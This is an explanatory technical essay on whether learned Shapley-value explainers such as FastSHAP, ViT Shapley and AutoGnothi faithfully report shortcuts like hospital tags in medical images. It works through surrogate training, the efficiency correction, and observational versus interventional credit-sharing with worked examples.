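# Do learned Shapley explanations stay faithful when the pretrained model is biased?

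## Shapley values, learned explainers and spurious correlations

Shapley values divide a machine-learning model's output for a single prediction among the features of its input, such as patches of an image or words in a sentence. Each feature gets a number that represents how much it contributed. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to split the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining models. Exact values take too much computation for a large model, so researchers now train a second neural network, called a learned explainer, to estimate them in one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output). The estimates are useful only if they describe the original model correctly, including anything it has learned wrongly.

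*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs and will soon be used at a hospital. Unknown to her, the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. She asks for an explanation of one positive diagnosis. The explanation should highlight the tag, because the network used it, even though this would look absurd to a doctor, who would expect the knee joint to be highlighted.

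Real networks pick up this kind of cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network on images from both and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the new images from the first two hospitals. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from a metal token that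 technicians place in the corner of the frame.

### How the credit is divided

A Shapley value starts from coalitions. A coalition is a subset of the input features that the model gets to see while the rest stay hidden, and the value function, written v, is the rule that gives each coalition a score. Most models can't take an input with holes in it, so whoever sets up the explanation has to decide what "hidden" means: a blank patch, a patch from some other image, or an average over plausible fillings. A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution to the model's output, averaged over all orders in which features can be added. For feature i out of d features, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, write it in this form:

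φᵢ(v) = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i, and the bracketed term is the difference i makes when it joins S. C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S| that lack i, so dividing by it gives every coalition size the same total weight. The combined weight, 1/(d · C(d − 1, |S|)), is also the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering, so the formula equals the average over orderings.

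Suppose the knee network has two features, the tag and the joint, and gives these invented probabilities of arthritis: 0.10 with both hidden, 0.80 with only the tag visible, 0.30 with only the joint visible, and 0.90 with both visible. If the tag comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, a gain of 0.70. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.65. The joint adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15.

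Shapley values depend on the value function as well as on the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If hiding an input sets it to 0, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/2, because the output is 0 when either is hidden. If hiding the first input leaves it at 1 and hiding the second sets it to 0, the second gets a value of 1 and the first gets 0. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases, and both sets of values are calculated correctly.

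Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

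The proof is short enough to work through on the knee example. It breaks the value function into simple games, each of which contributes a fixed amount only when all the features in a particular set are present. The tag's game contributes 0.70, the joint's contributes 0.20, and the pair's contributes −0.10, because the evidence partly overlaps and the two features together raise the score by 0.80 rather than 0.90. By the dummy axiom, features outside a set get nothing from its game. Symmetry and efficiency split each game's contribution equally among the features in its set. Linearity allows these shares to be added, which gives 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for the tag and 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 for the joint.

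Efficiency matters most for biased models. It ties the explanation to the model's output, whether or not that output is the correct diagnosis. If the network calls a healthy knee arthritic because of the tag, the Shapley values account for that wrong answer. The two values must also sum to 0.80, so an explainer that cuts the tag's share from 0.65 to 0.05 must add the missing 0.60 to the joint's share, and is then wrong about both. But the axiom constrains only the total, so an explainer could swap the two values, giving 0.15 to the tag and 0.65 to the joint, and still satisfy it.

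### Why anyone trains an explainer

Each feature is either visible or hidden, so d features make 2^d coalitions, each of which needs at least one run of the model. Twenty features make about a million coalitions, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact computation. A standard vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a grid of 196 patches. If each patch is a feature, there are 2^196 coalitions, a sixty-digit number.

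Sampling a limited number of coalitions reduces the computation, but the sampling must be repeated for every new input. Jethani and colleagues compared their learned explainer, FastSHAP, with a popular sampling method, KernelSHAP, on three tabular datasets with between 12 and 96 features. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to reach the accuracy that FastSHAP got from one forward pass. FastSHAP does most of its computation in advance, during training. Later work has adapted this approach. AutoGnothi, the method of *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), attaches a small side network to a frozen model, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains an explainer for neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are functions.

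KernelSHAP converges on the correct Shapley values for any input if it runs for long enough. A learned explainer is faster, but it gives a single answer whose quality depends on how its training went and on whether the input resembles its training data. Errors could therefore come from what the pretrained model learned, what the explainer learned, or both.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

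A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Judging what is meaningful depends on the task and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, ultimately takes domain expertise. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its own features, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the water is the evidence and the plumage is spurious. Some of these associations exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when every waterbird photo carries a photographer's signature.

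A shortcut is a spurious feature that the model relies on. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations, of which a given model uses only a few. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts in its notation. It first looks for attributes that correlate with the label, then tests which of them the trained classifier uses.

Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. I find it hard to explain this unless the network learned to recognise the hospital.

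Telling the two apart requires conflict cases, which are inputs where the spurious feature and the genuine evidence point to different labels, such as an arthritic knee without the tag. *DDxBasis* (2026) uses such cases to test medical image classifiers built on frozen encoders. It compares how well a classifier ranks patients when a cue agrees with the diagnosis and when the cue points the other way. For view position (the direction in which a chest X-ray was taken), the AUC differed by 0.225, which indicates heavy reliance on the cue. For film rotation, the difference was 0.046, below the preset threshold of 0.05. Filling in the black corners that rotation leaves on the film didn't shrink this difference, so the classifier was evidently not using the corners.

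In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), one attention head (a component that weights some patches over others) concentrated on the image corners in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, apparently because of printed annotations. This is good reason to suspect that the network uses a shortcut, but it does not prove it, because a head can attend to a patch without the final prediction depending on it.

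### What faithful means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the implausible explanations would help them spot wrong predictions, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

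They reject human-provided labels as a test of faithfulness for the same reason. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and a radiologist who marks where arthritis is visible shows where the network should look, not necessarily where it does look. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree that may vary across tasks and inputs. This suits learned explainers, which could do well on ordinary radiographs and badly on conflict cases.

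Shapley values measure how a model's output changes when features are added or removed, but don't describe how the model computes that output. Their scope is therefore narrower than that of Jacovi and Goldberg's question. A Shapley explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not the model is right.

### Two ways to inherit a bias

The claim that an explainer "inherits" its model's bias can refer to reported bias, where the model is biased and the explanation correctly shows it. An explainer that outputs 0.65 for the tag and 0.15 for the joint in the knee example is reporting bias in this sense. The claim can also refer to explainer error, which is the difference between the learned explainer's output and reference Shapley values computed directly from the model under a stated value function. The value function has to be stated because changing it can change the right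 answer, as the multiplication example showed.

When an explanation correctly shows that a model is biased, the explanation itself can easily seem faulty. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs and made saliency maps, which highlight the image regions most important to a prediction. The maps often highlighted laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds moved in the direction the maps implied, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly identified a flaw in the model. A radiologist would have preferred an explainer trained to highlight the lungs, but it would have hidden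 this flaw.

Even an accurate explanation may be hard to interpret. In Zech and colleagues' sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so an explanation can't trace that kind of shortcut to a single region. *Mask of Truth*, a study of what networks do when parts of medical images are masked, raises a related problem with photographs of the eye, where a model may focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it. The values assigned to patches can then be exact without revealing the bias. A more accurate explainer wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from using patches as the units of explanation.

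Explainer errors in either direction can mislead the engineer. If the explainer assigns 0.15 to the tag and 0.65 to the joint, she deploys a network that she should have rejected. If the network ignores the tag but the explainer assigns it credit anyway, she may reject a sound network; Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms of this sort with other attribution methods. The most troublesome errors are those that depend on the spurious feature. Errors unrelated to the tag tend to average out over many images, but if the explainer overstates the tag's contribution on every tagged image, averaging only makes the mistake look more certain. This could happen if tag and arthritis nearly always occur together in the explainer's training data, because the explainer then has few conflict cases, where only one is present, from which to learn how the network behaves.

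The engineer can't tell from the picture whether the network is biased. The explainer could highlight the tag when the network ignores it, or highlight the joint when the network relies on the tag. To check, she has to run the network with the tag hidden and then visible, and compare the change in output with the importance the explainer assigned to the tag.

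## How a side network learns to explain a frozen model

The engineer's check covers one feature in one image. A learned explainer is trained on a very large number of such comparisons, over many images and coalitions, so that it can estimate the result for a new image without hiding any features. FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi all train their explainers with almost the same two objectives. They differ in how they hide features and in what kind of network produces the estimates.

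### From a second network to a side network

FastSHAP (2021) uses a separate network as its explainer. For images, Jethani and colleagues built this network from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by replacing its final layers so that it output a 14 × 14 grid of values for each class. Training took about two and a half hours on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The explainer then processed 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds, compared with about 18 hours for KernelSHAP.

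Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, adapted the approach to transformers and named the result ViT Shapley. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block updates a list of numbers for every patch, called the patch's activations, using self-attention to mix information between patches. The ViT Shapley explainer starts as a copy of a classifier with one extra self-attention block and three further layers on top, and training adjusts all of its weights. Training took about 19 hours on Imagenette and 60 hours on MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Anyone who uses the method has to store and run two large networks, one to predict and one to explain.

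AutoGnothi removes most of this duplication because its side network reads the activations of the frozen pretrained model, or backbone, instead of processing the image from scratch. *Gnothi Seauton* reports tests on vision transformers of four sizes and on BERT, a language model used here to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

### The surrogate

An explainer needs scores for coalitions before it can learn from them. The backbone is a poor source of these scores because it learned from complete images and may behave erratically when most patches are missing. Covert and colleagues deleted random patches in several ways and compared the predictions with those for the full image. Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches removed. With more removed, the predictions diverged from the originals unless the model had extra training on partly hidden images.

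That extra training produces the surrogate, a model that takes a partly hidden input and is trained to reproduce the backbone's prediction for the complete one. In a transformer, self-attention gives each patch a weight that determines how much it influences the others. Setting a patch's score to a large negative number before the scores are converted to weights makes its weight zero, and doing this in every block gives the same output as leaving the patch out. FastSHAP, which has to work with other kinds of network, instead overwrites hidden features with a value that never occurs in real data.

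The surrogate's training minimises this loss:

L(β) = E [ D( f(x) ‖ g(xₛ; β) ) ]

Here x is a training image, and f(x) is the set of class probabilities that the backbone gives for it. The coalition s is a string of d zeros and ones, with a one for each visible patch, and xₛ is the image with only those patches visible. The surrogate is g, and β stands for its trainable weights. E is an average over images and coalitions. To draw a coalition, the training procedure picks a size at random between 0 and d, with every size equally likely, and then picks that many patches. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

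D( f ‖ g ) = Σ f_y · log( f_y / g_y ), summed over the classes y

It is zero when the two agree and large when the backbone gives a class a high probability but the surrogate gives it a low one.

This loss does not include the correct diagnosis. If the backbone gives a healthy, tagged knee a 0.90 probability of arthritis, the surrogate's target is 0.90. A surrogate that learns well therefore reproduces the backbone's mistakes.

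The surrogate often can't match f(x) exactly, because the hidden patches could contain many things. Covert and colleagues show that the best possible surrogate outputs an average:

g(xₛ) = E [ f(x) | xₛ ]

This is the backbone's mean prediction over all images that share the visible patches. Suppose there are ten such images, and the backbone gives six of them a probability of 0.90 and the other four 0.30. The best output is then 0.66. Jethani and colleagues chose this value function as FastSHAP's default partly for speed, since each coalition takes one run of the surrogate. The usual alternative fills in the hidden patches in many ways, runs the model on each version, and averages the results.

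### Fitting the explainer

Once the surrogate can score coalitions, the explainer learns to account for those scores. AutoGnothi and ViT Shapley use the loss that Jethani and colleagues introduced for FastSHAP:

L(θ) = E [ ( g(xₛ | y) − g(x₀ | y) − sᵀφ(x, y; θ) )² ]

subject to 1ᵀφ(x, y; θ) = g(x₁ | y) − g(x₀ | y)

The explainer φ, with trainable weights θ, outputs one value per patch for y, which only names the class to be explained. The surrogate's probability for that class is g(xₛ | y), x₀ is the image with everything hidden, and x₁ is the image with everything visible. The product sᵀφ sums the values of the visible patches. The loss is therefore the squared difference between the rise in probability from showing a coalition of patches and the sum of their values. The second line is the efficiency axiom.

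Coalitions for this stage come from a different distribution, the Shapley kernel:

q(s) ∝ (d − 1) / [ C(d, |s|) · |s| · (d − |s|) ]

|s| is the number of visible patches, and C(d, |s|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The kernel leaves out the empty and full coalitions, which the efficiency constraint already covers, and favours those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 196 patches, about 17% of draws either show a single patch or hide a single patch. A coalition of size 1 is about 49 times as likely as one of size 98.

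A theorem from 1988 proves that a least-squares fit with these weights and this constraint produces the Shapley values. The knee example is small enough to check. Showing only the tag raises the probability by 0.70, showing only the joint raises it by 0.20, and the kernel weights the two coalitions equally. Without the constraint, the best fit would be 0.70 for the tag and 0.20 for the joint, which add up to 0.90, but the constraint requires a total of 0.80. Subtracting half of the extra 0.10 from each value minimizes the squared penalty and gives 0.65 and 0.15, the Shapley values found earlier.

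KernelSHAP solves this fitting problem separately for each input, whereas a learned explainer uses a single set of weights, trained to fit the scores across all the training images. Training doesn't require computing true Shapley values, and Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error in terms of the loss. AutoGnothi trains on two images at a time, with 16 coalitions for each. It pairs every coalition with its complement, the set of patches that the coalition hides, to make the training signal less noisy.

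Neural networks don't satisfy a constraint like efficiency automatically, so the methods correct the raw outputs. They compute the gap between the required total and the actual total, and add an equal share of it to every feature:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (1/d) · [ g(x₁ | y) − g(x₀ | y) − Σⱼ φⱼ ]

Jethani and colleagues prove that this step never moves the estimates as a whole further from the correct values. On American census data, using it both in training and afterwards reduced FastSHAP's average distance to the reference values from 0.0501 to 0.0229. They left it out of their image experiments, so FastSHAP's values for an image need not add up to the change in the prediction.

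The correction can still make an individual value worse. Suppose the explainer underrates the tag at 0.45 and gets the joint exactly right at 0.15. The total is 0.20 too low, so the correction adds 0.10 to each feature, and the values become 0.55 and 0.25. The overall squared error halves, from 0.04 to 0.02, but half of the tag's missing credit has gone to the joint, whose value was already right. In an image with 196 patches, the same correction would divide the missing credit evenly among all of them.

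*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler way to train an explainer, called SimSHAP. For each training input, SimSHAP draws some coalitions, turns their scores into a rough estimate of the Shapley values, and trains the explainer to match that estimate by ordinary squared error. An estimate from a single coalition is very inaccurate. In the knee example, drawing the tag alone gives 1.20 for the tag and −0.40 for the joint, and drawing the joint alone gives 0.10 and 0.70. But the two estimates average to 0.65 and 0.15, and squared error pulls a network towards the average of its targets. Each pair also already sums to 0.80, which helps explain why SimSHAP can do without the correction step.

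Zhang and colleagues also show that FastSHAP's loss, like SimSHAP's, measures a distance to Shapley values, but weights the errors differently. SimSHAP also has no surrogate, which is a more important difference for biased models. It blanks out the hidden features and runs the original model on the rest. The explainer therefore learns from the original model's outputs, but on inputs unlike the model's training data.

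### The side network

AutoGnothi keeps both losses and changes the networks that minimise them. Its surrogate and its explainer are both side networks, built by a technique called ladder side-tuning. The side network has as many blocks as the backbone, each much narrower than its counterpart. In ViT-base, a common medium-sized vision transformer, the backbone describes each patch with 768 numbers. A reduction factor r sets the width of the side network, so r = 8 leaves 96 numbers per patch. A small trainable layer, the projection, compresses the output of each backbone block to this size and passes it to the matching side block:

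zᵢ = f⁽ⁱ⁾( zᵢ₋₁ ) and uᵢ = φ⁽ⁱ⁾( FC⁽ⁱ⁾( zᵢ ) )

The first equation describes the backbone's ordinary operation, in which block i transforms the previous block's output. In the second, FC⁽ⁱ⁾ is the projection, φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the side block and uᵢ is the side block's output. The explanation head, a final set of layers, turns the last side block's output into one value per patch and class. The equations printed in *Gnothi Seauton* don't connect each side block to the next, which would make every side block except the last useless. Presumably the working version passes each side block's output to the next one.

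Information flows only from the backbone to the side network, so the backbone's predictions stay the same. This also reduces the memory needed for training. Training normally traces a network's error backwards through all its layers to calculate how each weight should change. Here the tracing stops at the side network, and the backbone only runs forwards. The researchers calculate that training the ViT-base explainer one image at a time takes 367 MB of memory, compared with 1,600 MB for ViT Shapley's explainer.

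| ViT-base on Imagenette | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights, surrogate | 85.81 million | 2.23 million |
| Trainable weights, explainer | 104.72 million | 2.42 million |
| All weights needed to predict and explain | 190.53 million | 88.22 million |
| Time to predict and explain | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |

Most of the time saved comes from sharing the backbone. The image goes through it once, and from the same activations the original classification head produces the prediction and the side network produces the Shapley estimates. The total of 88.22 million covers the backbone and the explainer but is too small to include the surrogate. The efficiency correction needs the surrogate's score for the complete image, so applying it exactly to a new image would also require running the surrogate's side network, which would take a little more computation.

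Making the side network larger doesn't clearly help. The researchers tried reduction factors from 2 to 32 and recommended 8 as a compromise. The smallest networks scored worst on the test that adds patches in order of importance, but best on the test that removes them.

### Why the backbone stays frozen

The researchers also built two alternatives to the side network and tested them on ViT-base with Imagenette. The first, Froyo, freezes the backbone and trains only an explanation head on top of it. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations scored worse than AutoGnothi's. The second, Duo, trains a single network to both predict and explain. Its explanations were about as poor as Froyo's, and its prediction accuracy fell by 4.0%. During training, the two tasks often pulled the shared weights in opposite directions.

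Froyo's weakness may arise because its explanation head receives only the backbone's final output, while the side network also receives output from earlier blocks. By the final block, a classifier may have lost details that matter for dividing credit among patches. *Gnothi Seauton* instead attributes the weakness to a shortage of trainable weights, but the paper's own figures make this doubtful. Froyo uses ViT Shapley's explanation head, which has about 18.9 million weights (ViT Shapley's 104.72 million minus the backbone's 85.81 million), nearly eight times as many as AutoGnothi's entire explainer.

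Covert and colleagues had made a similar comparison with ViT Shapley two years earlier. When they froze the copied classifier inside their explainer and trained only the layers on top, the test loss was 4.339, compared with 4.318 when they trained everything. The difference is in the same direction as Froyo's result but much smaller, and it disappeared when they removed the extra self-attention block.

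The stronger argument against Duo is that training it changes the weights that make the predictions, so the finished explanation describes a new model. *Gnothi Seauton* compares this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. An engineer who wants to know whether the hospital's network relies on the tag could get a correct account of a different network, which might rely on the tag more or less than the original. Even if the accuracy hadn't dropped, the two networks could reach the same accuracy using different features.

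Freezing the backbone settles this for the predictions, but only partly for the explanations. The explainer learns from the surrogate's response to a hidden patch, not directly from the backbone's, and the surrogate has trainable weights of its own.

### Where bias could enter

The backbone is the first possible source of bias. If it relies on the tag, the surrogate's targets reflect that reliance, and an explainer that fits the surrogate well gives the tag a large value. The training is then working as intended, because the explanation shows a bias that the backbone has.

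The surrogate can add errors that the second stage cannot detect, because the explainer is trained on the surrogate's scores as if they were correct. Correlation in the data is one source of these errors. When the tag is hidden, the best surrogate averages the backbone's outputs over the images that share the visible patches. If nearly all arthritic knees in the data carry the tag, so do nearly all the images that match a visible arthritic joint, and the surrogate will score that joint almost as if the tag were visible. The joint can then receive credit for the tag's effect on the backbone's output.

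AutoGnothi's training recipe could also give the explainer a bias that the backbone doesn't have. The side network first trains for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) to predict the true labels. It then trains for 50 epochs on the KL loss to become a surrogate, and its weights become the starting point for the explainer. The arthritis labels correlate with the tag even if the backbone never learned that correlation, so the side network could learn it from them. The KL training should replace what the side network learned from the labels with the backbone's behavior, but it isn't guaranteed to do so completely.

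The Yelp results give some reason for concern. The backbone classified 90.1% of complete reviews correctly, while AutoGnothi's surrogate classified 92.8% correctly with words missing. A model that only imitated the backbone shouldn't be more accurate than it, especially with less information. If both figures come from the same reviews, the two models disagree on at least 2.7% of them. One possible cause is that the surrogate retained information from the labels. For the reviews where they disagree, explaining the surrogate's score would explain a prediction the backbone didn't make.

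AutoGnothi's side network trains on the same dataset as its backbone, so any shortage of conflict cases carries over. Masking patches helps to some extent. Even if every arthritic knee carries the tag, the surrogate scores some coalitions that contain the joint but not the tag, and these help the explainer separate the two. But only the surrogate receives the masked images. The explainer always receives the complete image, so the shortage remains in its inputs.

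The last possible source is the side network's input. ViT Shapley's explainer starts from the image and can change all of its weights, so it can learn to detect things that the classifier ignores. AutoGnothi's explainer receives only the backbone's activations, compressed from 768 numbers to 96. It can't recover a detail that the backbone discards early on, but this may do little harm, since that detail can't affect the prediction through the later blocks. A more worrying case is a backbone that encodes the tag clearly in its activations but makes little use of it in the final prediction. The side network could then use the tag as a signal for what kind of image it has, and adjust the values of all the patches accordingly.

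The researchers found that AutoGnothi's internal features resembled the backbone's more closely than other explainers' features did, and they took this as evidence of a natural link between predicting and explaining. But some resemblance is expected because the side network takes its input from the backbone. That resemblance would appear whether the side network had learned how much the prediction depends on the tag or only to recognise that a tag is present.

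## Theory: how correlated features share credit

When the tag and the joint are correlated, the joint can receive credit for the tag's effect even if the surrogate reaches the lowest possible training loss. A stronger correlation shifts more of the credit to the joint.

### What the surrogate converges to

To see why the best surrogate outputs the backbone's average prediction, fix one coalition and one set of visible patches, and take all the images that share those patches. The surrogate receives the same input for all of them, so it has to give the same output g each time, while the backbone's output f(x) varies. Write m for the average of f(x) over these images. Their part of the KL loss then splits in two:

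E [ D( f(x) ‖ g ) | xₛ ] = E [ D( f(x) ‖ m ) | xₛ ] + D( m ‖ g )

The first term on the right measures how much the backbone's outputs vary among the matching images, and the surrogate can't change it. The second term is zero when g equals m and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the surrogate outputs m. Because of the first term, even a perfect surrogate usually has a loss above zero, so the size of the loss doesn't show how close the surrogate is to m.

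The argument holds for each coalition separately, so the best surrogate doesn't depend on how often training draws each one, as Jethani and colleagues note. FastSHAP draws coalitions from the Shapley kernel and ViT Shapley draws every coalition size equally often, but the best surrogate gives the same averages for both. The sampling distribution still matters for a real network, because its limited capacity forces a trade-off between errors on some coalitions and errors on others.

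These averages are over the surrogate's training data, so they depend on the dataset as well as the backbone. Training a new surrogate on radiographs where the tag appeared at random would change the coalition scores, even with the same backbone.

Two real radiographs almost never share a patch exactly, so each training image is usually the only one that matches its own visible patches. A surrogate that memorised its training set would output f(x) for every coalition with at least one visible patch. All patches would then be interchangeable, so each would get the same Shapley value. A useful surrogate has to treat similar images as if they matched, and which images count as similar depends on the network and its training.

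### Two ways to fill in what is hidden

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call Shapley values observational if they use this kind of average. The main alternative is interventional Shapley values. For a set S of visible features, the two value functions are:

Observational: v(S) = E [ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Interventional: v(S) = E [ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

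x_S stands for the visible features of the input, and X_rest for the hidden features, which vary at random. The observational version fills in the hidden features with values that usually accompany the visible ones. The interventional version draws them from the whole dataset, whatever the visible features are. For images, the interventional version means pasting the visible patches onto many randomly chosen images and averaging the model's outputs.

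A feature that the model doesn't use always has an interventional value of zero, since replacing it never changes the output, but its observational value can be nonzero. The two values are equal if the features are independent of one another. Other papers call observational values "conditional" or "on-manifold", and interventional values "marginal" or "off-manifold".

### The object and the background

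Suppose every photo contains an object O and a background B. O is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and B is 1 for water and 0 for land. Half the photos show waterbirds, half have water backgrounds, and O equals B in 95% of all photos. The task is to predict O, but a shortcut model outputs B, whatever the bird.

For a waterbird on water, the observational score with everything hidden is 0.50, because half of all photos show water. With only O visible, the score is 0.95, because 95% of waterbirds are on water. With only B visible, or with both visible, the score is 1.

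B raises the score by 0.50 when it comes first and by 0.05 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. O raises the score by 0.45 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so its value is 0.225. O gets 45% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

For the interventional values, only one score changes. When O alone is visible, the background now comes from a random photo, so the score stays at 0.50. O adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and B gets the full 0.50.

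A clean model outputs 1 exactly when O = 1. By symmetry, its observational values for the same photo are 0.275 for O and 0.225 for B, so the background gets substantial credit even though the model ignores it. The table gives every coalition score for both models on this photo and on a conflict case, a waterbird on land.

| Model and photo | Values | None visible | O visible | B visible | Both visible | Value of O | Value of B |
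|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, O = 1, B = 1 | Observational | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Shortcut model, O = 1, B = 1 | Interventional | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Clean model, O = 1, B = 1 | Observational | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Clean model, O = 1, B = 1 | Interventional | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Shortcut model, O = 1, B = 0 | Observational | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.725 |
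| Shortcut model, O = 1, B = 0 | Interventional | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Clean model, O = 1, B = 0 | Observational | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.725 | −0.225 |
| Clean model, O = 1, B = 0 | Interventional | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 |

On the ordinary photo, the observational value of B is 0.275 for the shortcut model and 0.225 for the clean one. An error of 0.025 in each feature's value would be enough to make the two models look the same. The observational explanation understates the shortcut in one model and wrongly attributes some of it to the other. Forcing B's value to zero would correct the clean model's explanation but completely hide the shortcut in the other model.

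The conflict case separates the models much better. The land background gets −0.725 from the shortcut model and −0.225 from the clean one, a difference of 0.50 instead of 0.05. O is positive and B is negative for both models, so an engineer has to compare the sizes of the values and needs to know what a clean model's values would be. Averaging over the dataset removes most of this difference, because only one photo in twenty is a conflict case. The average size of B's observational value is about 0.30 for the shortcut model and 0.225 for the clean one, compared with interventional averages of 0.50 and 0.

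Real models often use both features. Suppose a model's output is w times B plus (1 − w) times O, where w is its reliance on the background. By the linearity axiom, its Shapley values are the same weighted mixture of the values for the model that uses only B and the model that uses only O. On the ordinary photo, the observational value of B is 0.225 + 0.05w, so it rises only from 0.225 to 0.275 as w goes from 0 to 1. The interventional value is 0.50w, which rises from 0 to 0.50. In the conflict case, the observational value is −0.225 − 0.50w, which is as sensitive to w as the interventional value.

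The same calculation works for any rate of agreement a between object and background. On an ordinary photo, the unused feature gets (a − 0.5)/2 and the used one gets the rest of the 0.50. At 80% agreement, the unused feature gets 0.15, and at 99% it gets 0.245. At 100%, each feature gets 0.25, so the two models' explanations are identical. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this last case as its opening example.

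With more features, the credit can spread further. Suppose a model uses only the patch with the hospital tag, but any one of 100 patches is enough to tell for certain whether the tag is present. The tag's patch then gets 1% of the observational credit, the same as each of the others. This is plausible because most regions of Zech and colleagues' NIH images were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The same problem arises with several classes, because any method that satisfies the Shapley axioms has to treat each output separately. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves this result.

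Janzing and colleagues explain that observational values satisfy the dummy axiom, under which a feature that adds nothing gets zero. The axiom concerns the value function, and in the observational value function, showing O raises the score from 0.50 to 0.95 because of the correlation in the data. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed a stricter axiom that applies to the model itself, under which a feature must get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Of the two kinds of values, only the interventional ones satisfy this stricter axiom.

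### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that only interventional values provide the explanation people are looking for. They draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes seeing that something has a value from setting it to that value. Seeing a waterbird in a photo makes a water background more likely, but pasting one in doesn't change the background. To find a feature's effect on the model's output, one has to set that feature and leave the others alone, as the interventional average does.

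This argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world. A model's inputs cause its output, however birds and water are related in reality. We can therefore give the model a combination of bird and water that has never been photographed, and its output still shows how the model behaves.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, including one on smartphone motion data. They defined the correct value of a feature as its coefficient times its difference from its average, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional value. By that measure, the observational values had larger errors. The experiments show how far apart the two kinds of value can be, but not which is right, since anyone who preferred observational values would reject the definition.

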